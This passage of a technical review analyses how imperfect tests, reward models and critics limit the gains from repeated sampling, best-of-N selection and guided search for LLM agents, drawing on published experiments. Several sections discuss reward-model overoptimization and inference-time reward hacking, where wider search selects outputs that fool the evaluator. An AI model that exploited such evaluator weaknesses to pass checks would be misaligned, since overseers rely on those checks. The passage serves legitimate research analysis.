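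The formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent, but real generators repeat themselves, sometimes almost word for word. Iyengar warns that near-duplicates may bias the results at large N. The ceiling also varies by task. In Iyengar's data from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the example tests published with each problem accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but many on a few. An agent's overall ceiling is the average over all tasks, so a few badly tested tasks can account for most of the loss.

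### What changes with more attempts and what stays the same

In the example above, the chance that at least one wrong attempt passes the evaluator is 57% after ten attempts and 98% after fifty. However, correct attempts that pass accumulate faster than wrong ones, and 31% of the answers the agent submits on this task are wrong whether it makes one attempt or a thousand. This share stays constant because the attempts are independent, so an answer that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first.

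Wider search raises the chance that the agent submits a wrong answer instead of nothing. On this task, that chance rises from 8% with one attempt toward 31% as the number of attempts grows. On a hard task with a solve rate of 0.01 and the same evaluator, it rises from 10% to 92%, while the chance of a correct submission rises only from 1% to 8%, so most of the added submissions are wrong. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for systems that take the highest-scoring response to a hard prompt. If the number of good responses is fixed, each additional bad one can only raise the chance of a false acceptance.

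Across a mixture of tasks, the wrong share of submitted answers rises with N, the number of attempts per task. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 0.2 and half have a solve rate of 0.01. The wrong share is 49% with one attempt per task and 56% with ten, and it approaches 61% as N grows further. It rises even though the evaluator is no less accurate, because the mix of submissions changes. With one attempt, 71% of submissions come from the easier tasks, whose attempts pass more often. As N grows, the agent submits answers for more of the hard tasks, and nearly all of those answers are wrong.

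An answer accepted late therefore deserves less trust than one accepted early. In this mixture, an answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 51% of the time. If the first 19 attempts fail the check and the twentieth passes, it is correct only 12% of the time, because after that many failures the task is almost certainly hard.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in attempts collected to train mathematical reasoning models. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took for one to pass, and had human experts regrade a sample of the accepted solutions. The more attempts a problem had needed, the more of its accepted solutions were wrong. Language-model judges that regraded the solutions underestimated how many were wrong.

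### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

The ceiling matters most for the popular idea of replacing one attempt by an expensive model with many attempts by a cheap one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this idea with real unit tests on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises that come with a few tests each. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both sets, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the evaluator and treated a program as correct if it passed the extended ones. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was therefore a false positive.

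They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. After they removed exercises with faulty tests, 150 remained in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+. One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen-6B, a small coding model, did this but also converted every number to an integer. It passed the original tests, which contain only integers, but failed the extended tests, which include decimals. In a random sample of ten false positives, they also found programs that broke on empty input and one that was too slow for large numbers.

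From these programs, the team calculated how often each model would be correct with unlimited attempts and the original tests as its filter. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relationship was close to a straight line across several model families. For some models the ceiling was below what GPT-4o achieved in one unfiltered attempt. Such a model cannot catch up however many attempts it makes, because

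P(strong model's attempt is correct) > P(weak model's attempt is correct, given that it passes)

and additional attempts change neither side. The agent in the first table has a ceiling of 69%, so it could never match a model that solves 75% of tasks in one try.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) shows that a weak model can produce the right patch when given many attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues don't dispute. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. An agent without those tests would still have to find the right patch among 250 candidates.

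Even the oracle was imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues had test suites that could give different verdicts on the same patch, so some patches passed only by luck, and 250 attempts gave many chances for that to happen. They got similar results when they excluded those issues, so luck probably explains little of the gain.

The bound is arithmetic and holds whenever its inequality does, but how often the inequality holds is less certain. Stroebl and colleagues tested 2024 models on short exercises with human-written tests, and they leave open what happens when a language model writes the tests. The effect also came largely from a subset of exercises, the 70 of 150 in HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 in MBPP+ where the original tests had a precision below 90%. The gap between weak and strong models was wider on these exercises, and better tests for them would probably raise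 the weak models' ceilings considerably.

### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

In the accept/reject model, additional attempts never reduce the success rate, but they can make an agent less useful, because a program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program. In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues gave the agent one point for submitting a correct program, subtracted a fixed penalty for a wrong one, and gave it zero if nothing passed within K attempts. They used 200 programs per HumanEval exercise, reshuffled them 1,000 times, and repeated the calculation with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8. They did not deduct points for computation.

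When the penalty for a wrong answer that passes the evaluator was set to 4, the best number of attempts (K) was 5 or less for all four models tested, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. If the penalty is high enough, the best K is zero, meaning the agent should not try at all.

Even when attempts are free, they can lower the expected score, because a wrong answer may pass the evaluator. On a single task with a known solve rate, each attempt changes the expected score by the same amount, a − C · f(1 − p), where C is the penalty for a wrong submission. The agent should therefore either keep going until something passes or never start. With the evaluator from the first table, attempts are worthwhile at a solve rate of 0.2 if C is below 2.25, but at a solve rate of 0.01, C has to be below 0.09.

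The best K is three or five because the agent doesn't know whether its task is easy or hard. Stroebl and colleagues model every task as one or the other, and they fit this model to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. In their fit, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table gives the chances at each attempt if all earlier attempts failed the tests.

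| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Correct and passes | Wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. If the penalty for a wrong submission equals the reward for a correct one, the third attempt loses more on average than it gains, so the agent should stop after two. If the penalty is twice the reward, the agent should stop after one. If it is ten times the reward, even the first attempt loses on average.

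HumanEval fits this explanation because most of its exercises are either easy or hard for a given model, with few in between. But the researchers could not explain why the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models. They also had no estimate of how much harm a false positive does in any real deployment. The value of C would differ greatly between a security patch and a throwaway script, so the figure of five attempts is not a general rule.

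### Stronger models make mistakes that pass more often

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that pass the tests, those from weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar reused their HumanEval samples and found that a wrong program is more likely to pass if it comes from a stronger model. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between solve rate and this false-positive rate was 0.97.

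Part of the apparent conflict is a matter of terms. What Stroebl and colleagues call the false-positive rate is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus the precision. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Bayes' rule connects the two:

odds that an accepted program is wrong = (f / t) · (1 − p) / p

A stronger model has a higher *f*, which raises the odds, but it also writes fewer wrong programs, which lowers them. The table combines Iyengar's false-positive rates with illustrative solve rates of 10% and 85%, on the assumption that the tests accept every correct program.

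| Per 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and all pass | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong | 900 | 150 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong but pass | 13.5 | 46.5 |
| Wrong share of accepted programs | 12% | 5% |

The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker model's, but its ratio of wrong to correct programs is 51 times lower. Its accepted programs are therefore more likely to be correct.

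This outcome depends on the tasks being easy for the strong model. If it solved only 30% of a harder benchmark and its false-positive rate stayed at 31%, then 42% of its accepted programs would be wrong. An agent developer who upgrades the generator and moves to harder tasks at the same time could therefore get less reliable accepted answers than before.

The better model's mistakes probably pass partly because of how mistakes are measured. A program counts as wrong if it fails the extended tests. GPT-4o seldom fails on ordinary inputs, so a large share of its failures must be on the unusual inputs that only the extended tests include. Vicuna's programs more often fail on everything.

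*Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern with language-model evaluators across three domains. Wrong solutions from weak generators tended to contain surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that made them easy to reject. Strong generators more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from that mistake, so their wrong solutions looked sound. Evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions from more capable generators, and they accepted nearly all correct solutions from strong generators.

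Some of the problem is easy to fix when the evaluator gives scores, because the acceptance threshold can be adjusted, unlike with a fixed set of unit tests. Iyengar used 19 reward models to compare wrong answers by Llama 3.1 70B and 8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong.

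A false-positive rate depends on both the generator and the evaluator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong output its own chance of passing. An evaluator can catch random errors well and still miss the errors its generator tends to make. Finding the ceiling on an agent's gains from search therefore requires measuring the evaluator on that agent's own mistakes, and measuring it again when the generator changes.

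### When the agent submits the highest score

In best-of-N selection, the agent submits its highest-scoring attempt, so the evaluator's precision among the very highest scores, rather than its average precision, limits the gains from search. If precision is poor among those top scores, more attempts can make the agent worse even when wrong answers carry no penalty.

Suppose an evaluator gives low, middle and high scores, and 100 typical attempts at a task divide up as follows.

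| Score | Correct | Wrong | Precision at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Middle | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Low | 0 | 70 | 0% |

The evaluator looks good because it ranks a correct attempt above a wrong one in 93% of pairs, counting ties as half. The agent breaks ties at random, so its success rate is the sum, over all scores, of the chance that a score is the highest in the batch times the precision at that score. With ten attempts, the highest score is low 3% of the time, middle 71% of the time and high 26% of the time. The success rate is therefore 0.71 × 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.33, or about 59%. With a hundred attempts, the highest score is high 95% of the time.

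| Attempts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected success | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.35 |

Success peaks at about ten attempts and then falls towards 33%, the precision at the high score. Iyengar proves that, in general, the success rate of the selected attempt converges to the precision of the highest score that ever occurs as the number of attempts grows. If the agent in this example instead picked at random among all attempts with a middle or high score, its success would rise steadily to 67%, the precision of that combined group.

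With real score distributions, choosing the attempt with the highest score can be more or less accurate than selection by language-model judges. Iyengar tested the combined score from Weaver, a system that merges many weak evaluators into one. On MATH-500, the attempt with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the number of attempts, compared with about 81% for accept/reject selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring attempt was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once about each attempt (46% to 49%).

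Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the decline begins. Best-of-N selection succeeds if the best-scoring correct attempt beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of correct attempts follow a bell curve with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong attempts follow one with μw and σw. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few attempts the means dominate. With many attempts the spread does, because it multiplies the part that grows. If correct attempts score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, success first rises and then falls towards zero. The two maxima draw level at about

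n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2 (σw − σc)²) )

The formula is very sensitive to the spread of wrong attempts' scores. Suppose correct attempts score 1.5 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong attempts is 1.5, n* is about 90. If it is 1.25, n* is about 66 million. Pairwise accuracy, the share of correct–wrong pairs that the evaluator ranks properly, would hardly differ between the two cases, at 80% and 83%. Yano and colleagues show that going from one attempt to two raises success exactly when pairwise accuracy is above 50%, but it is of little use for predicting the effect of a hundredth attempt.

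The turnover point only approximates the best number of attempts. It doesn't account for how rare correct attempts are. If only one attempt in a hundred is correct, wrong attempts get far more chances at a high score, and the decline should start earlier. Real scores also may not follow bell curves at the extremes. Iyengar's forecast for highest-score selection on SWE-bench Verified was 5 points too high using the scores' actual extremes and 7 points too low using bell-curve extremes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives more general conditions under which selecting harder on an imperfect score must eventually reduce true quality.

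### Has success actually fallen in experiments?

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported the decline in the first paper on trained evaluators for language-model reasoning, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a six-billion-parameter evaluator to predict whether a solution to a grade-school maths problem was correct, then used it to pick the best of many solutions. Performance improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. They attributed this to a large enough search finding solutions that fool the evaluator. They settled on 100 solutions, which captured most of the benefit with a quarter of the computation.

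Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small evaluator did much better than a small generator with a large evaluator. They suggest that the evaluator may have relied on rather coarse rules of thumb instead of checking each solution thoroughly. This could explain why high scores were unreliable, since such rules can separate typical good solutions from typical bad ones and still fail on the oddest solution out of a thousand.

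Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the curve systematically. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained smaller "proxy" models to imitate it. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator wrote many responses, a proxy chose the best, and the gold model scored the choice. The gold score for best-of-*n* selection followed a parabola:

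gold score gained = d(α − βd), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

*d* measures how far selection has moved the output from what the generator normally writes. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β) and shrinks after that. α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict each proxy's peak gain. Because *d* depends on the logarithm of *n*, it grows slowly, from 1.9 at a hundred responses to 2.9 at ten thousand. This may be why no decline appears in many best-of-N experiments, which stop at 8 or 64 responses.

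More training data for the evaluator raises the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of human-style comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 responses for the best gold score. The peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain, but either way each further gain requires multiplying the data. Gold scores come from another model and are not the same as correctness. A fall in the average gold score could mean many slightly worse responses or a few terrible ones.

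*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same rise and fall in ordinary best-of-N selection and attributes it to unusual responses, which the evaluator scores less reliably because they differ from its training data. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related effect in models that control robots. As N grows, selection increasingly favours actions whose predicted scores are too high. This setting is closer to that of the agents considered here than maths problems are, because the system acts on its choice.

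### Nearly full coverage, 43% success

The widest gap between finding a correct answer and choosing it comes from mathematics. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 128 problems from the MATH benchmark 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers per problem to 98.44% with 10,000, or all but two of the problems. They then tried to select an answer without the oracle by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 answers. From 100 to 10,000 answers, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of about one problem. Iyengar, using the same released answers, puts majority voting at about 43%.

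Majority voting fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If 5% of answers to a problem are correct and 20% agree on the same mistake, the mistake will usually win a small vote and almost always win a large one. As the number of answers grows, the vote settles on the most common answer, so in the limit voting solves exactly the problems where that answer is correct. Wider search adds coverage on problems where correct answers are rare, so voting gains almost nothing from it.

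The reward model could in principle recognise a rare correct answer, so it is less obvious why it did no better. Perhaps few of the correct answers came with sound reasoning for it to recognise. MATH checks only the final answer, so a model can reach it by luck after nonsensical reasoning, and 10,000 attempts give it many chances to do so. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that answers 0.27% of MATH problems correctly in one attempt, answered 57% correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts. It seems unlikely that it reached most of those answers by sound reasoning.

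Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems easier than MATH. The reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. Even on problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. So on GSM8K, there were sound solutions for a better evaluator to select. On MATH, lucky guesses that no evaluator could justify choosing may account for some of the gap between 43% and 98%.

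## What happens when the evaluator scores unfinished attempts?

Any score for an unfinished attempt is a forecast, because the attempt has no answer yet. A finished answer is already right or wrong, even if the evaluator can't tell which, so a forecast can be wrong in ways that a judgement of a finished answer cannot. A search that acts on the forecast may discard an attempt that would have succeeded.

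### What the forecast has to predict

In the Game of 24, a number puzzle that researchers use to test search, the player must make 24 from four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. With 1, 3, 4 and 6, the winning first move is 3 ÷ 4, which leaves 0.75, 1 and 6, because 6 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 24. Another tempting first move, 4 × 6 = 24, is correct arithmetic but leaves 1, 3 and 24, which can't be combined to make 24.

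A process reward model that checks only whether each step is correct would approve both moves, while a value function must score them differently. The right value for 3 ÷ 4 also depends on the generator. A program that tries every combination will always reach a solution from there, but a language model that never tries dividing by a fraction won't.

A value function's scores can therefore become inaccurate when the generator changes. Suppose one coding model completes 50% of the repairs it begins with a small patch and 10% of those it begins with a rewrite. An evaluator trained on its attempts will give higher scores to small patches. A newer model might complete 60% of the repairs it begins with a small patch and 80% of those it begins with a rewrite, but the old evaluator would still steer it away from rewriting. Search can also make scores inaccurate, because an evaluator trained on unguided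 attempts predicts what happens when the model continues without guidance, but during a search the evaluator influences every later step.

Zainullina and colleagues saw signs of staleness in their critic for software agents when they used it on attempts by GPT-4o. They had trained it on attempts by several versions of their own agent but none by GPT-4o, and its prompt named the version whose success it had to predict. Its average score still separated GPT-4o's successful attempts from its failed ones, but in the successful attempts the score stopped rising partway through. The researchers suggest that the lack of GPT-4o attempts in the training data may explain this.

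### How pruning errors compound

Suppose a search prunes its unfinished attempts ten times, and each time it has a 95% chance of keeping at least one that the generator could still turn into a correct answer. The chance that such an attempt remains after all ten rounds is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chance is 99% per round, one remains about 90% of the time. After 30 rounds, the two chances fall to 21% and 74%.

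This calculation assumes that the selections are independent, but real mistakes probably cluster on certain tasks. Suppose the evaluator never discards the last viable path on half the tasks and discards it 10% of the time per selection on the other half. The average survival rate at the first selection is still 95%, but a viable path survives ten selections on 67% of tasks instead of 60%.

The calculation also assumes that a lost path can never be recovered. This is true of a search that permanently deletes partial solutions, but too pessimistic for a coding agent that makes a bad edit, sees a test fail and reverses the edit three turns later.

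### When independent sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much pruning worsens results on maths problems. They used step-level beam search. At each step, the generator proposes K partial solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the search keeps the best *b*. The generator then continues each of these in K/b ways, and the process repeats until the search has *b* finished solutions. In the main comparison, K/b was eight and *b* went up to 32.

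The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, both fine-tuned for the benchmark being tested, GSM8K or MATH. The researchers trained two evaluators from each generator, a value model and a process reward model. For comparison, the generators also wrote *b* complete solutions independently, with no evaluator. The researchers measured the coverage of both methods.

Guided search was far ahead of independent sampling when it produced only one solution, and on GSM8K the process reward model raised coverage by more than 20 percentage points. But independent sampling was ahead at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided by the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows how many points of coverage guided search gained or lost relative to independent sampling with DeepSeekMath.

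| MATH difficulty level | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The losses at 32 solutions were generally larger on harder problems, where search is supposed to help most. Part of this pattern may be a ceiling effect, since both methods probably solve nearly all of the easiest problems with 32 tries. When the researchers left level 5 out of the training data, the value model's loss on level 5 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The generator had not trained on those problems either, so the evaluator may not be the only cause.

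The process reward model did worse than the value model at 32 solutions, but this isn't a fair test of the two ideas. The process reward model was trained on a public dataset that Yu and colleagues found had noisy and missing labels, which they suspect hurt its performance.

To find out why guided search failed, the researchers examined the problems it left unsolved when it used the value model to keep eight of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator finish each candidate several times and counted the candidate as viable if any of these completions reached the right answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, were selection failures, in which the generator produced at least one viable candidate but the evaluator kept none.

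That definition of viable is generous, because on MATH, 64 candidates with 16 completions each give the generator 1,024 chances to reach the right answer at every step. If one completion in a thousand were right, a step would contain a "viable" candidate 64% of the time. Some of these selection failures therefore probably involved candidates that even a good evaluator would have ranked low.

The evaluator's ranking was nevertheless poor. In one test, instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, Yu and colleagues used a random draw that gave high scores only a slight advantage. The random draw kept a viable candidate more often, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on the level 5 problems left out of training. Perhaps the eight highest-scoring candidates tended to be similar, so they were often all wrong together. The researchers tested individual selections, though, and did not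 report whether the whole search solved more problems.

The main weakness of the comparison is that coverage credits independent sampling with a correct solution even if the final evaluator would not choose it. A user with 32 solutions still has to pick one, and the evaluator's precision limits how often that choice is correct. Guided search might cover fewer problems but leave a higher proportion of correct solutions to choose from, so it could still lead to more correct final choices. Yu and colleagues did not measure this. They point out that coverage is the right measure when an exact checker is available, as in formal theorem proving.

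The results for a single solution avoid this problem because there are no other solutions to choose from. But a guided solution with eight candidates per step takes roughly eight times as much generation as an independent one, so independent sampling would catch up sooner if both methods generated the same amount.

### Lookahead pathology in games

Researchers studying game-playing programs found in the 1980s that more search can lead to worse decisions. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that a program that knows the exact value of every position can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. When the values are approximate, a larger search usually helps, but it isn't guaranteed to.

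Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, review early work in which programs for artificial board-splitting games chose worse moves when they searched deeper. Later research found this effect strongest when each position offered many moves, nearby positions had unrelated values, and the evaluator could give only a few different scores. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, posted online in 2013, reports that the effect disappeared in board splitting when a new evaluation function corrected a flaw in the old one.

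A web agent's judge that can return only "complete", "on track" or "failed" gives few different scores. But two partial repairs that differ by one command are usually about equally likely to succeed, which should make the effect weaker than in board splitting. These games also have two players, though Nguyen and Ramanujan note that other researchers have seen the effect in single-agent problems.

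Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that UCT, the kind of tree search behind LATS, can get worse with more search even with a perfect evaluator. The proof requires a very large exploration weight, about 330 for a search of 100 nodes, so it has little direct bearing on agents with ordinary settings. Their experiments, which used imperfect evaluators modelled on a chess engine's scores, suggest that the effect occurs in a range of artificial games.

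### Guiding a software agent that cannot go back

Beam search continues the same partial attempt in several ways, which is difficult when each attempt changes its own software container. Zainullina and colleagues used two methods that never go back to an earlier step of an attempt. One is one-step lookahead, in which the critic chooses each action before the agent runs it. The other is trajectory selection, a form of best-of-N selection where the critic scores the last action of each complete attempt, so it only has to predict whether the work is correct.

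The generator was Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned on its own successful attempts. The critic was Llama-3.1-70B, fine-tuned on 80,000 successful and failed attempts. The table gives success rates on 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with four candidate actions per turn. If an attempt ended without a submission, for example because the agent ran out of context, the team restarted it up to ten times.

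| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no critic | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection among 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and selection among 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Selection among 10 attempts | 37.6% | not tested |
| Lookahead and selection among 10 | 44.1% | not tested |

Lookahead improved the Qwen-based agent's results by nearly ten points and GPT-4o's by seven. The critic had never trained on GPT-4o's attempts, so a critic can evidently still be useful for an agent it wasn't trained on.

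These rates measure whether the selected attempt was correct, so they don't depend on a perfect final choice. Lookahead also improved coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt was correct, whereas Yu and colleagues found the opposite at high sample sizes. With five attempts, lookahead raised the Qwen-based agent's coverage from 41.8% to 51.2%. With 15 attempts, it raised coverage from 54.0% to 62.0%.

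The difference has several likely causes. Each attempt here starts afresh, so a bad choice ruins at most one, whereas in beam search the finished solutions can share their early steps and one bad selection can ruin them all. A software agent can also notice a mistake and correct it. But Zainullina and colleagues stopped at 15 attempts, and the advantage of lookahead was already shrinking, so independent attempts might still catch up if there were many more of them.

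Fifty tasks is also a small sample. On all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the Qwen-based agent solved 40.8% with eight candidates per turn and selection among 15 attempts. It solved a larger share of the 50 tasks with less search, so the smaller set was probably a little easier for it.

### What makes a better critic

Zainullina and colleagues also varied the critic while keeping the generator the same. They used lookahead with four candidates on the same 50 tasks, this time without restarting failed attempts.

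| Model from which the critic was trained | Success with lookahead |
|---|---|
| No critic | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points across repeated runs. Even a critic about a tenth of the generator's size helped, and the best large one helped more than twice as much. It is less certain which of the two large models is better, because the team tuned its training settings for Llama-3.1-70B and reused them for the others. Success also tended to fall when the team trained the critic on less data, though it again used settings tuned for the full set.

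The labels used to train the critic also affected the agent's success rate. The simplest label for an action is the final outcome of its attempt, but then a good edit gets a 0 if the agent later ruins the patch. Another option is the critic's own score for the next action, which is less noisy but repeats the critic's mistakes. TD(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method, blends the two, with λ = 0 relying on the next score and λ = 1 using only the final outcome. The agent succeeded most often at λ = 0.7.

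A discount factor, γ, sets how much a delay reduces the value of success. Suppose γ is 0.95 per turn. Five extra turns spent running tests would reduce an action's score by 23%, so the critic would give skipping the tests a higher score unless running them made success at least 29% more likely. Zainullina and colleagues found that the agent succeeded more often as γ approached 1, which shrinks the penalty for delay. Attempts became longer, and the agent was less likely to skip important steps such as testing or reproducing the bug.

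Lookahead stopped improving at eight candidates per turn. One reason may be that the search was finding actions that the critic overrated, as suggested by failed attempts having higher average scores with lookahead than without it. The researchers expect that making the critic more robust would take several rounds of retraining on such attempts, after which lookahead could benefit from more than eight candidates.

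### Replacing only the value model

Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, compared critics on ten times as many tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. The agent proposed several actions on each page and took the one with the highest estimated value. They tested five value models with each of two generators on 500 tasks. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, so the figures are coverage rates.

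| Value model | GPT-3.5 Turbo as generator | GPT-4o as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B distilled from the reasoning model R1 | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.4% | 25.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after further training | 36.6% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |

Replacing the generator changed success by at most four points, while replacing the value model changed it by up to 16. Mendes and Ritter think the generator mattered so little because both generators proposed varied actions. The standard error is about two points, so training the Llama model clearly helped, but its four-point gap to GPT-4o with the first generator may be due to chance.

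The further training used no information about whether an attempt had succeeded. For each page, the program had the current value model score the pages that the proposed actions led to, and used the best score as the new label for the original page. The model then trained on a description of the best action, the page it led to and the reason for that page's score, followed by the label. About 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks were enough for this training.

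The written explanations appear to have been essential. In a smaller test, success was 30% before training and 34% after training on the numbers alone. It was 32% when the text also described the next action and page, and 42% when it added the reason. All four rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a set of 50 tasks, so the first three would differ by only one or two tasks. A second round of training on WebShop brought no further gain because the model had difficulty predicting more than one page ahead.

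*QLASS* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained its critic on real outcomes instead. Its agent, based on Llama-2-7B, explored each training task as a tree, and *QLASS* labelled every action with the best discounted reward that any explored continuation had reached. If one continuation succeeded and another failed, the label was close to 1, although the average result was 0.5. That label is reasonable if the critic will later guide the agent to the good continuation, but too optimistic if the agent has to continue without it.

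The trained critic then chose each action. Lin and colleagues compared this, on the same search budget, with an oracle that picked the best of six complete attempts. The table gives average rewards out of 100.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Oracle picks the best of six | Critic chooses each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| SciWorld (science experiments), new cases | 53.0 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
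| ALFWorld (household tasks), new cases | 67.2 | 69.4 | 82.8 |

A learned critic used during the attempt therefore beat a perfect judge used at the end. But the judge had little to choose from. On ALFWorld, picking the best of six attempts was only 2.2 points better than making a single attempt, so the six must have succeeded or failed together on most tasks. A critic can help then by steering the agent towards actions it would rarely complete by itself. In one ALFWorld task, the unguided agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter as instructed, then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. The critic gave "close fridge" a score of only 0.10.

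This result does not show how much the critic's accuracy contributed, because Lin and colleagues did not test a less accurate critic in the same role. They did compare their labels with two alternatives, the average reward and the final reward copied to every step, and theirs worked best. But in that comparison they used the critics to produce training data for the agent, and then measured the retrained agent.

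### Stopping a failing attempt early

An agent can also use partial scores to decide when to give up on an attempt. The simplest rule is to stop as soon as the evaluator's estimate of success falls below some threshold, but this can discard many attempts that would have succeeded, even if the estimates are calibrated. Suppose 99,000 attempts score 0.005, 1,000 score 0.5, and both scores are accurate. The first group contains 495 successes and the second contains 500, so a rule that stops everything below 0.01 would lose about half of all the successes. Checking after every step increases the losses, because each check is another chance to stop by mistake.

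*E-valuator* offers a stopping rule with a limit on this kind of error. Its false-alarm rate is the share of attempts that the rule stops even though they would have succeeded. To set up the rule, the user collects finished attempts with known outcomes and their scores at every step. Simple classifiers then estimate the chance of success, *g*, from all scores up to a given step. If π is the overall success rate, the evidence of failure is

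M = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π)

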